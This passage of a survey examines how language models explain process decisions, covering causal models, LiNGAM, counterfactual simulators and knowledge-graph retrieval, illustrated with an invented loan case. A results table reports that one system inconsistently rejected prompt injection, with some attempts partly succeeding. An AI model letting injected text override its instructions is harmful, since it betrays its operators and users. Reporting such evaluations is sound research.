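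The process rules may even make it harder to identify which input the decision tree uses. Extended LIME removes impossible cases, but some of them are needed to tell the type of agent and the score apart, as with the default flag and the loan grade.

### Why fines for hazardous parking take so long

Fahland and colleagues demonstrate the full system on a simulated log of parking fines. One step is to check whether the car is in a hazardous place, such as a sidewalk or a crosswalk. If it is, staff submit an extended fine and call a tow truck. The user asks why these fines take so long to process.

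The process view covers the branch for hazardous parking, which has 249 cases. In this view, submitting the extended fine comes directly before calling the tow truck. A language model with only this view could reasonably conclude that the durations of the two steps add up, so that a delay in submitting the fine also delays the truck.

The causal view, however, shows no dependency between the two activities, so staff can do them at the same time. In the simulation, the truck always arrives after the extended fine is in. Suppose the form takes 20 minutes and the truck takes 60. If both start together, the case takes 60 minutes. Halving the time to fill out the form would save nothing, while halving the time to get a truck would save 30 minutes.

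The third view contains importance values for four attributes that the context service added to the log. The JSON groups them by activity, but they are easier to compare in order of size:

| Importance | Attribute | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Filling out the hazardous circumstances | Submitting the extended fine |
| 0.6 | Choice of towing company | Calling the tow truck |
| 0.2 | Driver's credits | Submitting the extended fine |
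| 0.1 | Region in the city | Checking for hazardous parking |

This view adds possible reasons for a step being slow, which neither graph contains. Without it, a language model could report that the truck takes a long time, but any reason it gave would be a guess. The view lets the answer include the choice of towing company as a possible reason.

Fahland and colleagues conclude from the importance values that the reason for the hazardous location is the most important factor in the delays. This conclusion fits poorly with the causal view. If the truck always finishes last and doesn't depend on the form, describing the hazard faster wouldn't close the case sooner. It would be better to examine the towing company, despite its lower value of 0.6.

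The views would be consistent if 0.9 were the attribute's importance for the time it takes to submit the fine rather than for the length of the whole case. The grouping by activity makes this plausible, but the JSON doesn't specify it. The values aren't shares of the total delay, since they add up to 1.8.

For this example, the user selected all three views, so the prompt combined them with the question. A language model that relied on the largest number would blame the form. To prevent this, the prompt could state what each value measures and tell the model to use the causal view when the question is how to shorten the process.

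The importance values also describe only the surrogate, which X4Process trained on the log. In a real city, a value of 0.9 wouldn't establish that the hazard details slowed anybody down, or that the people handling the fines took them into account. The city could investigate this by giving some staff a shorter form and comparing the times.

### Comparing answers with different views

Fahland and colleagues used the pizza example to compare a language model's answers with and without causal knowledge. They simulated 10,000 orders in which the kitchen prepares dough, sauce and toppings, assembles the pizza, bakes it and boxes it. If the delay exceeds a threshold, the customer gets compensation. The researchers gave ChatGPT a written description of either the process view or the causal view, then asked it which activities affected the decision to compensate.

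ChatGPT listed all the activities leading up to the decision when given the process view, but when given the causal view it left out kneading the dough and fetching the sauce, which weren't on the causal path in the late orders.

The shorter list is more useful if the causal graph is right, and the simulation settings suggest that it is. Toppings could take up to 45 minutes, compared with 30 for dough and 17 for sauce, so late orders were probably waiting for toppings. But ChatGPT seems mainly to have repeated whichever graph it had, so it would probably have repeated an error in the causal graph just as fluently.

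For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree to distinguish late orders from punctual ones. In the tree, the number of toppings had an importance value of 0.998 and the type of dough had 0.002. They caution that the dough could still have a causal effect. In the simulation, thin dough takes five minutes longer than thick dough on average, so it could delay an order whose toppings are ready early. A language model given only the importance values might tell the kitchen that the type of dough never makes an order late.

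A single exchange with a 2023 chatbot can't establish how reliably language models use such evidence. Fahland and colleagues varied the views more systematically in their later user study, but they measured perceived fidelity, not faithfulness.

Two papers from 2025 vary other parts of the pipeline. *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* applies the SAX approach to government services and compares how well different language models write the explanations. *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* tests how explanation quality changes as the input data shrink. In the second paper, one language model explains a process model that software has discovered from the data, and another scores the explanation from 1 to 10 for completeness, identification of bottlenecks and suggestions for improvement. The researchers average the scores of five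 explanations at each data size because the scoring is variable and subjective.

Explanations score highly if they mention all major activities and propose concrete improvements. This scoring could hide the most important effect of having less data. If the lender dropped case D from its log, the clerk would disappear from the process model. An explanation of the remaining model could cover every activity in it and still omit the main reason for the eleven-day wait. The scoring model would need the full log to detect the omission.

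### Explaining a forecast about a running case

In predictive process monitoring, a model forecasts how an unfinished case will continue, such as whether a bank will approve a loan or when it will decide. If a user asks why the model made its forecast, the forecasting model is the system to explain, so analysts can compute attributions from it without a surrogate model.

The inputs are harder to describe than those of a credit model, because they form a sequence. A SHAP value for the seventh event in a case means little to most readers. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* therefore uses directly-follows relations to divide the history into segments and computes a SHAP value for each segment. This also reduces the computation SHAP needs, since five segments have only 32 subsets. A language model could then describe a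 stretch of the process, such as everything between the identity check and the clerk's work, without combining the values of individual events itself.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a forecasting network that explains its own predictions, without a language model. The paper measures faithfulness as the share of explanations that a check confirms are sufficient for the prediction. On this measure, the network did much better than a standard network whose predictions were explained afterwards by a separate method. Such explanations would be useful evidence for a language model, because a sufficient set of inputs is easier to put into words correctly than a list of signed numbers.

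*From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer, Majlatow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets factory planners discuss forecasts with language-model agents. The system learns from the event logs of steps such as pressing, bending and grinding, and forecasts how long a step will take, with a margin of error (for example, 8.2 hours of cutting, plus or minus 1.1). The agents divide the work of explaining the forecast, trying out other scenarios and checking the results.

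The agents can also retrieve stored explanations, ranked by how similar they are in meaning to the question. Reusing explanations makes the answers more consistent, but a retrieved explanation may be about a different order or an older version of the forecasting model. Storing the case number and model version with each explanation would let the agents reject those that don't apply. Pfeiffer, Majlatow and colleagues report that domain experts' trust increased in early experiments, but this is an improvement only if the explanations are correct.

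### Adding decision tables

A process model shows that an application can go to a clerk, but not necessarily under which conditions. Decision tables can supply these conditions. Each row pairs a set of conditions with a result. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, represents the tables in a form that both business staff and programmers can read. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) uses DMN models to control what a language model does. Its running example is a fictitious loan decision based on salary and credit score.

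The lender's table for the step after the identity check might have two rows:

| Income papers | Next step |
|---|---|
| Complete | Income verification |
| Incomplete | Clerk requests missing papers |

A language model given this table, the trace of case D and an attribute recording that the applicant's papers were incomplete could write to her: "Your income papers were incomplete, so we sent your application to a clerk. This step finished seven days after your identity check." A reviewer can check the reason against the table and the attribute, and the seven days against two timestamps. If staff can override the table, the lender also needs a record of the rule they applied in her case.

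## Supplying a causal model

The decision table and the timestamps don't show whether the applicant would have got an answer sooner if their papers had been complete. To work that out, the lender needs a causal model, which describes how the steps depend on each other precisely enough that the lender can change one step and recalculate the rest.

### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* calls these variables endogenous and the outside influences on them exogenous. The equations determine the causal graph, because each variable gets an arrow from every other variable in its equation.

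For the four applications in the invented event log, the equations might be

```
file complete       = identity check + 7 × m
income verification = file complete + u₁
credit record       = identity check + u₂
decision            = max(income verification, credit record) + u₃
```

Each name stands for the day a step finished. The variable m is 1 if papers are missing and 0 otherwise, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are waiting times with causes outside the model. The decision needs both documents, so it follows whichever arrives later. In the three quick applications, u₁ was one or two days, u₂ was one to three, and u₃ was always one.

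Researchers write an intervention that sets m to 0 as do(m = 0). Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe an intervention as deleting the arrows into the variable, forcing its value and recalculating whatever depends on it. Suppose the lender's website stops accepting applications with missing papers. If waiting times stay the same as in the quick applications, someone who passes the identity check on day 1 will get a decision between day 3 and day 5, rather than on day 10 or 11 as with missing papers.

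A counterfactual is about one case that has already happened, so it keeps that case's own waiting times. For the applicant who waited eleven days, one works out from the log that u₁ = 1, u₂ = 9 and u₃ = 1, then sets m to 0 and recalculates. The last column of the table uses a different equation for the credit record.

| Step | Day it finished | With complete papers | With complete papers, if the credit record waits for income verification |
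|---|---|---|---|
| File complete | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Income verification | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit record | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Decision | 11 | 11 | 4 |

Complete papers would have made no difference to her under the original equations, because her credit record would still have arrived on day 10. The new website would help future applicants but wouldn't have helped her.

However, nine days is a suspiciously long wait for a credit record. Perhaps staff don't request it for incomplete files until they have verified the income. If so, her credit record came one day after income verification, and complete papers would have brought the decision on day 4. Both explanations fit her row in the log exactly, so a language model that has only the log can't determine whether the missing papers delayed the decision by a week or made no difference.

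### Why order doesn't establish cause

*The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) shows that guessing the causal arrows from the order of events can lead to mistakes. In its simulated bank, accepting a loan triggers both emailing the client and archiving the records. The email takes 7 to 9 seconds and archiving takes 10 to 12, so the email always finishes first. Two standard process-discovery algorithms therefore drew a chain from acceptance to email to archiving.

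Anyone who reads this chain causally will conclude that a faster email would bring archiving forward. It wouldn't, because archiving depends only on the acceptance. Fournier and colleagues define the difference in terms of interventions. The time of activity A, written t(A), affects the time of activity B if there are two values c₁ and c₂ for which

P( t(B) = b | do(t(A) = c₁) ) ≠ P( t(B) = b | do(t(A) = c₂) )

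Delaying the email leaves the archiving times as they were, while delaying the acceptance shifts them.

### Where the arrows come from

A lender can rarely run such experiments on its applicants, so it has to get the arrows another way, such as by asking the people who do the work. A clerk will know whether the credit record waits for income verification. But staff sometimes describe the official procedure rather than what they do, so the lender should compare their answers with the log. For example, case B rules out the claim that the credit record always waits.

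When software makes the decision, its program already contains the causal links. Love and colleagues use this for robots controlled by behaviour trees, diagrams of checks and actions that the robot works through in order. Their algorithm converts the tree into a causal model, adds what the developers know about the robot's surroundings, and searches for changes that would have led to a different action.

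In one example, a robot leads a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence instead. The search finds that the user's frustration level was 0.8 and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This answer comes from the robot's decision rules, so it is faithful to them if the conversion is correct. Love and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation has no such guarantee when developers simply put the tree in its prompt.

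A lender could treat its grading rules in the same way, but no program contains the equations for steps that people carry out. The lender would have to estimate the arrows for those steps from data.

### LiNGAM on activity times

Fournier and colleagues estimate arrows from timestamps with an existing algorithm, the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model (LiNGAM). For two activities, the model is

t(A) = e₁

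t(B) = β × t(A) + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent of each other. A correlation between the two times is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one depends on the other. LiNGAM instead fits a straight line in each direction and examines the errors. In the correct direction, the errors don't depend on the variable that makes the prediction.

In an invented example, activity A finishes on day 1 or 2, and B finishes one or two days later. All four combinations are equally common. The best line for predicting B is A + 1.5, and the best line for predicting A is 0.5 × B.

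| A | B | Error when predicting B from A | Error when predicting A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.5 | 0 |

Whichever day A finishes, the error in predicting B is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5. When A is predicted from B, the error is zero if B finishes on day 2 or 4 and half a day if it finishes on day 3. This difference shows that B depends on A. If the times followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the errors would be independent in both directions and LiNGAM couldn't determine which depends on the other.

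The method depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in a real office. The least plausible is probably that the equations are linear. A decision that needs two documents has to wait for the later one, so its timing depends on the maximum of their arrival times, which is not a linear function. In one of their tests, Fournier and colleagues simulate closing an application after the email and the archiving, but they compute the closing time by adding the times of both activities. LiNGAM correctly found the arrows from both activities to the closing. If the office instead waited for both to finish, archiving would always finish last in one version of the test, and a faster email would not change when the application closes.

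The log must also contain every common cause. If staff shortages delay both income verification and the credit record, the two times will rise and fall together, and LiNGAM may draw an arrow between them. The published procedure makes this problem worse by analysing activities two at a time. When it compares the email with archiving, it leaves out their common cause, the acceptance. The errors should then depend on the predictor in both directions, which Fournier and colleagues say can't occur. They report that LiNGAM still found the correct graph in these tests, but giving the algorithm all the activities at once would be safer.

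The other assumptions are easier to check. At most one activity's duration may follow a normal distribution, and Fournier and colleagues suggest skipping pairs that break this rule. The process can't have loops, so if a clerk returns a file twice, the analyst has to treat each return as a separate activity. The time between activities must also be negligible. In an office with queues, the analyst can add waiting time as an activity if the log records when each step started.

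Fournier and colleagues simulated logs of 9,999 cases that met the assumptions, and LiNGAM found the intended graph each time, including when the discovery algorithms drew a chain. They also applied LiNGAM to a hospital log of 1,050 sepsis patients. Process discovery put registration, ordinary triage and sepsis triage in a sequence, whereas LiNGAM drew arrows from registration to both kinds of triage and none between them. However, some patients waited a long time for sepsis triage after a quick ordinary triage, and the researchers suspect a shortage of doctors caused the delay. The log doesn't record such a shortage, and nobody knows the true graph.

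The way time is measured can also change the explanation. Fournier and colleagues studied payment requests that university staff resubmitted after an administrator had rejected them. In 136 cases, the administrator, a budget owner and a supervisor each had to approve the new request. When the researchers measured every time from the start of the case, the administrator's approval had a direct effect on when the payment request went out. When they measured from the preceding activity, this effect disappeared, because that method keeps only links between consecutive activities. A letter explaining a late payment could therefore mention the administrator or only the supervisor, depending on a measurement choice that its readers would not see.

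Applications that skip the clerk are a further problem for the lender, because they have no clerk time to analyse. In *The WHY in Business Processes*, a follow-up with the same main title, David, Fournier and colleagues (2025) present a way to combine the causal graphs of different routes into one graph that shows where the routes diverge. They tested it on three public and two private datasets.

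### Which events caused this forecast

LiNGAM describes a process in general, but explaining one forecast, such as a prediction that a bank will refuse a loan, requires knowing which events in that case led to it. Changing one event at a time can miss a sufficient cause, as with the applicant whose grade and income were each low enough on their own for a refusal.

The theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced, handles such cases. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* applies it to event logs. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

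1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Other values of X would have prevented the outcome, possibly while some further variables W stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The degree of responsibility of a fact is 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. If a fact belongs to several causes, the formula uses the one with the smallest total. Changing both the grade and the income would reverse the refusal, so together they are the cause, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the grade alone had blocked the loan, its responsibility would be 1.

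The set W matters when one cause acts before another can. In an example from the paper, a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion, but without the reaction, high potassium from the same transfusion would have killed them soon afterwards. If one holds fixed the fact that the potassium didn't kill them, removing the reaction saves them, so the reaction counts as a cause.

The paper's software, AC4PM, can't compute this exactly, because nobody has the equations of a real process. It starts from recorded cases and adds 100 that a neural network generates to resemble the case in question. It then looks for cases with a different forecast and identifies which changed events were enough to alter it. A set of changed events counts as a cause if it changes the forecast and no smaller set in the data does.

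AC4PM gives each event in S a score of 1 / (1 + |S|). It ignores W, and without W the formal definition gives 1 / |S|. Both formulas rank events in the same order, but an event that changes the forecast by itself scores 1/2 instead of 1. A letter based on AC4PM's scores can name the most important event, but it shouldn't quote the score as a share of responsibility.

The researchers compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets from nine real event logs, with cases of up to about 1,800 events. They trained two forecasting models on each dataset, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. For each model, they explained ten correct forecasts ten times each.

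With the neural network, AC4PM gave more stable explanations than LIME on 17 of the 22 datasets. With XGBoost, each method gave the more stable explanations on 11. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets with either model.

They also measured how many of the top-ranked events were needed before every recorded case with those events got the same forecast. AC4PM usually needed fewer events than LIME. SHAP needed fewer than AC4PM in 11 of the 20 comparisons where it finished, although the paper describes AC4PM's explanations as consistently smaller than SHAP's. AC4PM was slow on long cases, taking over eleven minutes per explanation on one dataset.

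A stable method isn't necessarily faithful, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. The size measure comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it checks the events against the model's forecasts, but only across recorded cases. The researchers leave a comparison with known correct explanations to future work. None of this uses a language model. One could turn the ranked events into prose, but would have to check that step separately.

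### Arrows, results or a simulator

Developers can pass causal knowledge to a language model in three ways. For the applicant who waited eleven days, they would look like this:

| What the language model receives | Example | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of arrows | "The decision depends on income verification and the credit record" | Work out the effect of a change |
| A computed result | "With complete papers, the decision would still have come on day 11" | Put the result into words |
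| Access to a simulator | A tool that reruns her case with any change | Choose the changes and interpret the results |

SAX4BPM uses the first way. Arrows are compact and cover many questions, but they leave out the equations. The list in the table is correct for her case, but it doesn't contain enough information to work out that the decision would still have come on day 11. A computed result avoids this problem but covers only a question that somebody thought of in advance.

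*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system of the third kind for autonomous vehicles. A user might ask why a car changed lanes. The language model gets a description of the road and of what the vehicles did, then sends queries to a driving simulator. With these queries, the model can remove a vehicle, add one, force one to make a certain manoeuvre at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing.

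The simulator goes back to the relevant moment, makes the change and lets the driving software control the vehicles from there. The language model reads the result, drafts an explanation and either sends another query or stops. It can do this up to ten times before writing the final version.

In one scenario, car 0 moved left as car 1 merged into its lane. When DeepSeek-V3 had the simulator keep car 0 in its lane, car 0 had to slow down sharply. When car 1 didn't merge, car 0 drove on smoothly without changing lanes. The explanation is therefore based on evidence from the software that made the decision, which a list of causal arrows can't provide.

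Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness against an expert's account and, separately, for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. It also used the explanations to guess the car's goal and next action from four options. Without an explanation, it guessed 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly. Each cell below gives the result without the simulator, then with it.

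| Language model | Correctness | Preference | Goal guessed | Action guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

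Correctness rose for all five models, but part of the increase may come from how the researchers chose the explanations. For AXIS, they reported the round with the best combined correctness and preference scores from the same judge, whereas the baseline had only one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the simulator doesn't help. The guesses are better evidence because the researchers didn't select on them, but the standard error of each percentage is about ten points.

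Access to a simulator also doesn't ensure that the language model will query it usefully. In later rounds, Llama tended to remove a vehicle that it hadn't tested before and then base its whole explanation on the result. Models with up to 7 billion parameters only copied text from the prompt.

A language model with access to the lender's scoring model could check advice such as "choose a shorter term" before putting it in a letter. A simulator of the whole loan process would need equations for the human work, and it is uncertain where those would come from.

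### Whether language models use the causal knowledge

A correct list of arrows helps only if the language model reasons correctly from it. Fournier, Limonad and Skarbovsky (2024) tested this in *Towards a Benchmark for Causal Business Process Reasoning with LLMs*. Their prompt describes three activities, where C occurs before A, A occurs before B, and C causes both A and B to execute. This is the email and archiving problem in abstract form. A language model that confuses order with cause will answer that A causes B.

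The researchers derived the correct yes/no answers from logical rules and asked five language models each question ten times. Some questions were about order, some about causes and some about both. Four more were about speeding up an activity, such as "If we shorten A, will B be shortened?"

| Language model | Order | Cause | Both | Shortening an activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
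| GPT-4 | 85% | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Merlinite 7B | 58% | 66% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 56% | 15% | 55% |

Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o could repeat and combine the stated relations perfectly, but it did much worse at working out the effect of a change, which is the ability needed to explain a delay. The wording may account for part of the difficulty, though. In the benchmark, "shortened" means that an activity finishes earlier. A model could reasonably answer that starting B sooner doesn't make B shorter, but that answer would count as wrong.

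These models are all old, and the questions cover only one of the five situations the researchers planned to include. Current models would probably do far better on three activities. The results are less informative about a real process with dozens of activities and unusual dependencies.

More recent tests separate a model's use of the prompt from its use of prior knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives models causal facts that repeat their general knowledge, add to it, contradict it or are irrelevant to the question. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) has models estimate probabilities for an effect with two possible causes and compares their estimates with those of 48 students. Some versions of the task replace familiar names with meaningless strings, so the models have to rely on the stated relations.

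A lender could run the same test. If a language model answers correctly when the steps are called "step xq7" and "step bt2" but changes its answer when they are called "identity check" and "income verification", it is relying on prior assumptions about how lending works.

A language model can depart from computed results as well as from the arrows of a causal graph, although computed results should be easier to use. In Yang (2024), *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 predicts what would have happened to loans from the online platform LendingClub at a different interest rate. GPT-3.5 is prompted to simulate four credit experts who discuss the loan until they agree. The prompt contains details of the loan and borrower, averages for the platform, the actual outcome, and the counterfactual prediction of a mixture cure model, a statistical model that estimates whether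 and when a borrower repays or defaults.

The language model therefore had the statistical model's answer, but its own predictions matched that answer for only 53.8% of loans. For example, one borrower repaid a loan at 14.99% interest in 36 months. The statistical model predicted repayment in 8 months at 13.08%, and GPT-3.5 predicted 22 months.

Yang sees such differences as a sign that GPT-3.5 evaluates the statistical prediction critically. Across all loans, the statistical model predicted that the new rates would cut the share of defaults from 12.34% to 6.22%, which Yang considers a rather large drop. GPT-3.5 predicted 9.65%, which Yang takes as evidence that GPT-3.5 can correct the statistical model's mistakes. But nobody observed outcomes at the new rates, and the prompt included the actual outcome, which could have pulled GPT-3.5's predictions towards it.

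Yang also checked two common-sense rules. A loan that defaulted should still default at a higher rate, and GPT-3.5 followed this rule in 85.3% of cases. A loan that the borrower repaid should still be repaid at a lower rate, and GPT-3.5 followed this rule in 99.6% of cases. The newer GPT-4o followed both rules for every loan in a sample of 10,000. This shows that its answers were consistent, but they could still be wrong.

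The 53.8% comes from a prompt that requested a new prediction and invited the experts to disagree, so it isn't a failure rate for explanations. A letter has to explain a decision already made. If the lender used the statistical model to set the interest rate, an explanation that replaces 8 months with 22 is unfaithful to that decision, even if 22 is the better forecast. The prompt for a letter should include an instruction to report the computed result unchanged, and software can compare the numbers afterwards.

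### When the language model makes the decision

If a language model itself refuses the loan, no known equations describe the decision, but the model is easy to rerun. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that a counterfactual about the model's output requires only changing the prompt and generating new answers. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a single rerun shows only one possible answer.

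An agent that acts on its environment is harder to rerun. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) represents such an agent with four variables: the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the feedback from the environment and the final report. Changing the prompt may change the actions, so a rerun also requires a model of how the environment would have responded to them.

Reruns show the effect of one change at a time. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to estimate a whole causal graph of the concepts that a language model uses. For a medical task, the concepts might include headache and sensitivity to light. The method has four phases:

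1. The language model classifies a set of texts, for example as descriptions of migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, and the method keeps a rewrite only if few other concepts change.
4. A causal discovery algorithm estimates the arrows between the concepts and the classification.

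The researchers applied this to three language models and three tasks. There is no true graph to compare with, so they tested whether the concepts with arrows into the classification could predict it. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions, with the average for other sets of concepts in brackets.

| Language model | Diagnosis (chance: 33%) | Film review sentiment (chance: 50%) | Preferred answer (chance: 50%) |
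|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% (61%) | 80% (77%) | 79% (74%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% (59%) | 84% (78%) | 83% (78%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% (56%) | 80% (75%) | 64% (62%) |

The graphs did better than the average alternative every time, by two to eight percentage points. But good prediction doesn't show that the arrows are causal, since a concept that merely accompanies the real cause can predict just as well. In the diagnosis results, about a third of the model's answers also remain unexplained. If a lender wrote letters from a graph like this, many of the letters could give reasons that don't lead to the decision the applicant received.

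The same language model also proposes the concepts, labels the texts and judges the rewrites, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that its errors can carry over into the graph. It might label a headache as evidence for migraine because that is the usual view, even though the word did not influence the model's own diagnosis. Matton and colleagues' method, which compares the concepts an explanation cites with the measured effect of changing them, would be a useful check on individual arrows in the graph.

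*ARGORA* (2026) doesn't have to estimate the graph because it uses the graph to make the decision. Arguments for and against an answer form the graph, and fixed equations compute the decision from their strengths. Deleting the link between two arguments and recalculating shows the link's exact effect. This faithfully explains how the arguments led to the decision, but not why the language models produced those arguments.

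## Retrieving facts from a knowledge graph

The facts about one refused loan may be spread across an event log with the dates, an analysis file with the SHAP values, and a policy document with the grading rules. A language model needs facts from at least two of these sources to explain that a past default lowered the applicant's grade and that the low grade led to the refusal. A knowledge graph can store all these facts as triples linked to the application. A program can then start at the application and follow the links to collect the facts for the explanation.

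### One decision in triples

Here is part of an invented graph for the applicant whose grade fell from B to D:

| Triple | What it describes |
|---|---|
| (application 52, is for, car loan) | The case |
| (application 52, has, past default) | The case |
| (car loan, has maximum term, 36 months) | The domain |
| (past default, lowers, loan grade) | The grading step |
| (risk model 3, learned from, 2025 loan records) | The model's training data |
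| (risk model 3, has input, loan grade) | The model |
| (risk model 3, has input, default flag) | The model |
| (risk model 3, produced, prediction 88) | The prediction |
| (prediction 88, concerns, application 52) | The prediction |
| (prediction 88, has result, refusal) | The prediction |
| (attribution 1, belongs to, prediction 88) | The attribution |
| (attribution 1, is for, loan grade) | The attribution |
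| (attribution 1, has value, 0.75) | The attribution |

An attribution involves a prediction, an input and a number, but a single triple can relate only two things. The graph therefore gives the attribution its own node and describes it with three triples.

Car loans would still have a maximum term of 36 months if the lender had used a different scoring model, so this fact can't show by itself why risk model 3 refused the loan. But the attributions would probably have been different. Only triples about the model and its prediction are directly relevant to whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

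Even those can mislead. Risk model 3 takes the default flag as an input, but the flag doesn't affect its output. The grading rule doesn't describe the model, but an explanation of the whole procedure must include it. Developers could label each triple with what it describes, as in the right-hand column, and tell the language model which kinds of triple it may cite as reasons.

In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built a graph of this kind for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Machine-learning models use the screw's geometry and the arm's attributes to predict whether a placement will succeed. The graph extends ML-Schema, a vocabulary for describing models, datasets and experiments. The graph covers the tasks, hardware, models, data and model explanations, including Shapley values.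 SAX4BPM's Neo4j database, by comparison, mainly stores events and activities.

Language models can help put domain facts into a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing Process Planning* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes ARKNESS, which builds a graph from machining handbooks and datasheets. It splits each document into paragraphs and has a language model list the entities in each paragraph and the relations between them, with a short description of each relation.

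This saves a lot of manual work, but it can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one paragraph of the lending policy limits car loans to 36 months and the next allows 60 months for electric cars. A triple extracted from the first paragraph alone would be wrong for applicants buying electric cars. Storing the source passage with every triple would let a reviewer find such errors.

### Choosing a route through the graph

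A large graph doesn't fit in a prompt, so the system has to select. One option is to have the language model write a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs. Bayer and colleagues decided against this because a faulty query is one more source of error. Instead, their program shows the language model (GPT-4o) a little of the graph at a time and lets it decide where to look next:

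1. **Choose a class.** The program lists the kinds of node in the graph, such as datasets, models and tasks. The language model returns the classes that are relevant to the question. If it finds none, the program tries a simpler request.
2. **Choose a starting node.** The language model picks the individual node, or nodes, that best match the question.
3. **Expand.** The program looks up the node's properties and links and adds them to the conversation. The language model either requests more nodes or writes the codeword STOP. The search also ends if a request returns nothing new.

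The search eventually ends because the graph is finite and the program keeps everything it has retrieved. The language model then writes its answer from the collected facts.

Bayer and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences. The language model first chooses the class "Dataset", then the node for that particular dataset. The expansion leads from this node through the models trained on the dataset to the task they perform, ScrewPlacement. The final answer gives this as the only task linked to the dataset, which matches the answer the researchers wrote by hand.

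The word "only" is harder to justify than the rest of the answer, because the search ends when the language model classifies the retrieved information as sufficient and writes STOP. Nothing checks whether there is a second task one link further away. A correct database query would return every linked task.

If the search stops too early, the lender could lose half of the explanation. Starting at application 52, the search might find the prediction and the attribution for the loan grade but stop before it reaches the past default that lowered the grade. Adding a fixed rule to the program, such as always retrieving whatever determined the most important input, would be safer.

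### Rating answers that are already correct

Bayer and colleagues had 20 people with professional AI experience rate the system's answers, eight written for developers and eight for workers. The raters scored helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length from 1 to 5. Most scores were in the middle of the scale or higher. The answers for developers scored slightly better and more consistently than those for workers, and opinions differed most about length. Participants wanted a short summary first, followed by the details.

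Since all the raters had worked with AI, their scores are weak evidence of how well factory workers would understand the answers.

The researchers verified the facts in every answer before the study so that the ratings would concern only presentation. This is a sensible way to study presentation, but it means the ratings can't show whether the graph made the answers more accurate or more faithful. The raters also had no answers written without the graph for comparison.

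A separate set of 24 questions tested the system under more difficult conditions. For each question, the researchers decided in advance what a good response would look like. They report the results in words, without a score for each category:

| Category | Result |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | The system usually assumed one meaning instead of asking |
| Contradictions and false premises | It corrected most of them with facts from the graph |
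| Questions outside its subject | It rejected clear cases but overreached on broad or abstract ones |
| Overgeneralised or biased questions | It sometimes challenged the premise |
| Confusing instructions | It often gave guidance on actions it couldn't perform |
| Questions that combine tasks, models and datasets | It was consistent when the graph held the data, but sometimes assumed unsupported details |
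| Prompt injection (text meant to override the system's instructions) | It didn't reject this consistently, and some attempts partly succeeded |

The paper doesn't name the category for the fifth result, but it seems to fit this one. The system did well on questions that combine several parts of the graph, which are closest to what a loan explanation requires. But its handling of ambiguity would be a problem for a lender. "Why was I refused?" can be about the model or the procedure, and an assistant that picks one without saying so may answer a question the applicant didn't ask.

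### Explaining a predicted risk of death

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses a knowledge graph both to predict whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and to explain those predictions. The graph is SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology in which "is a" links connect specific concepts to more general ones (for example, acute heart failure is a kind of heart failure).

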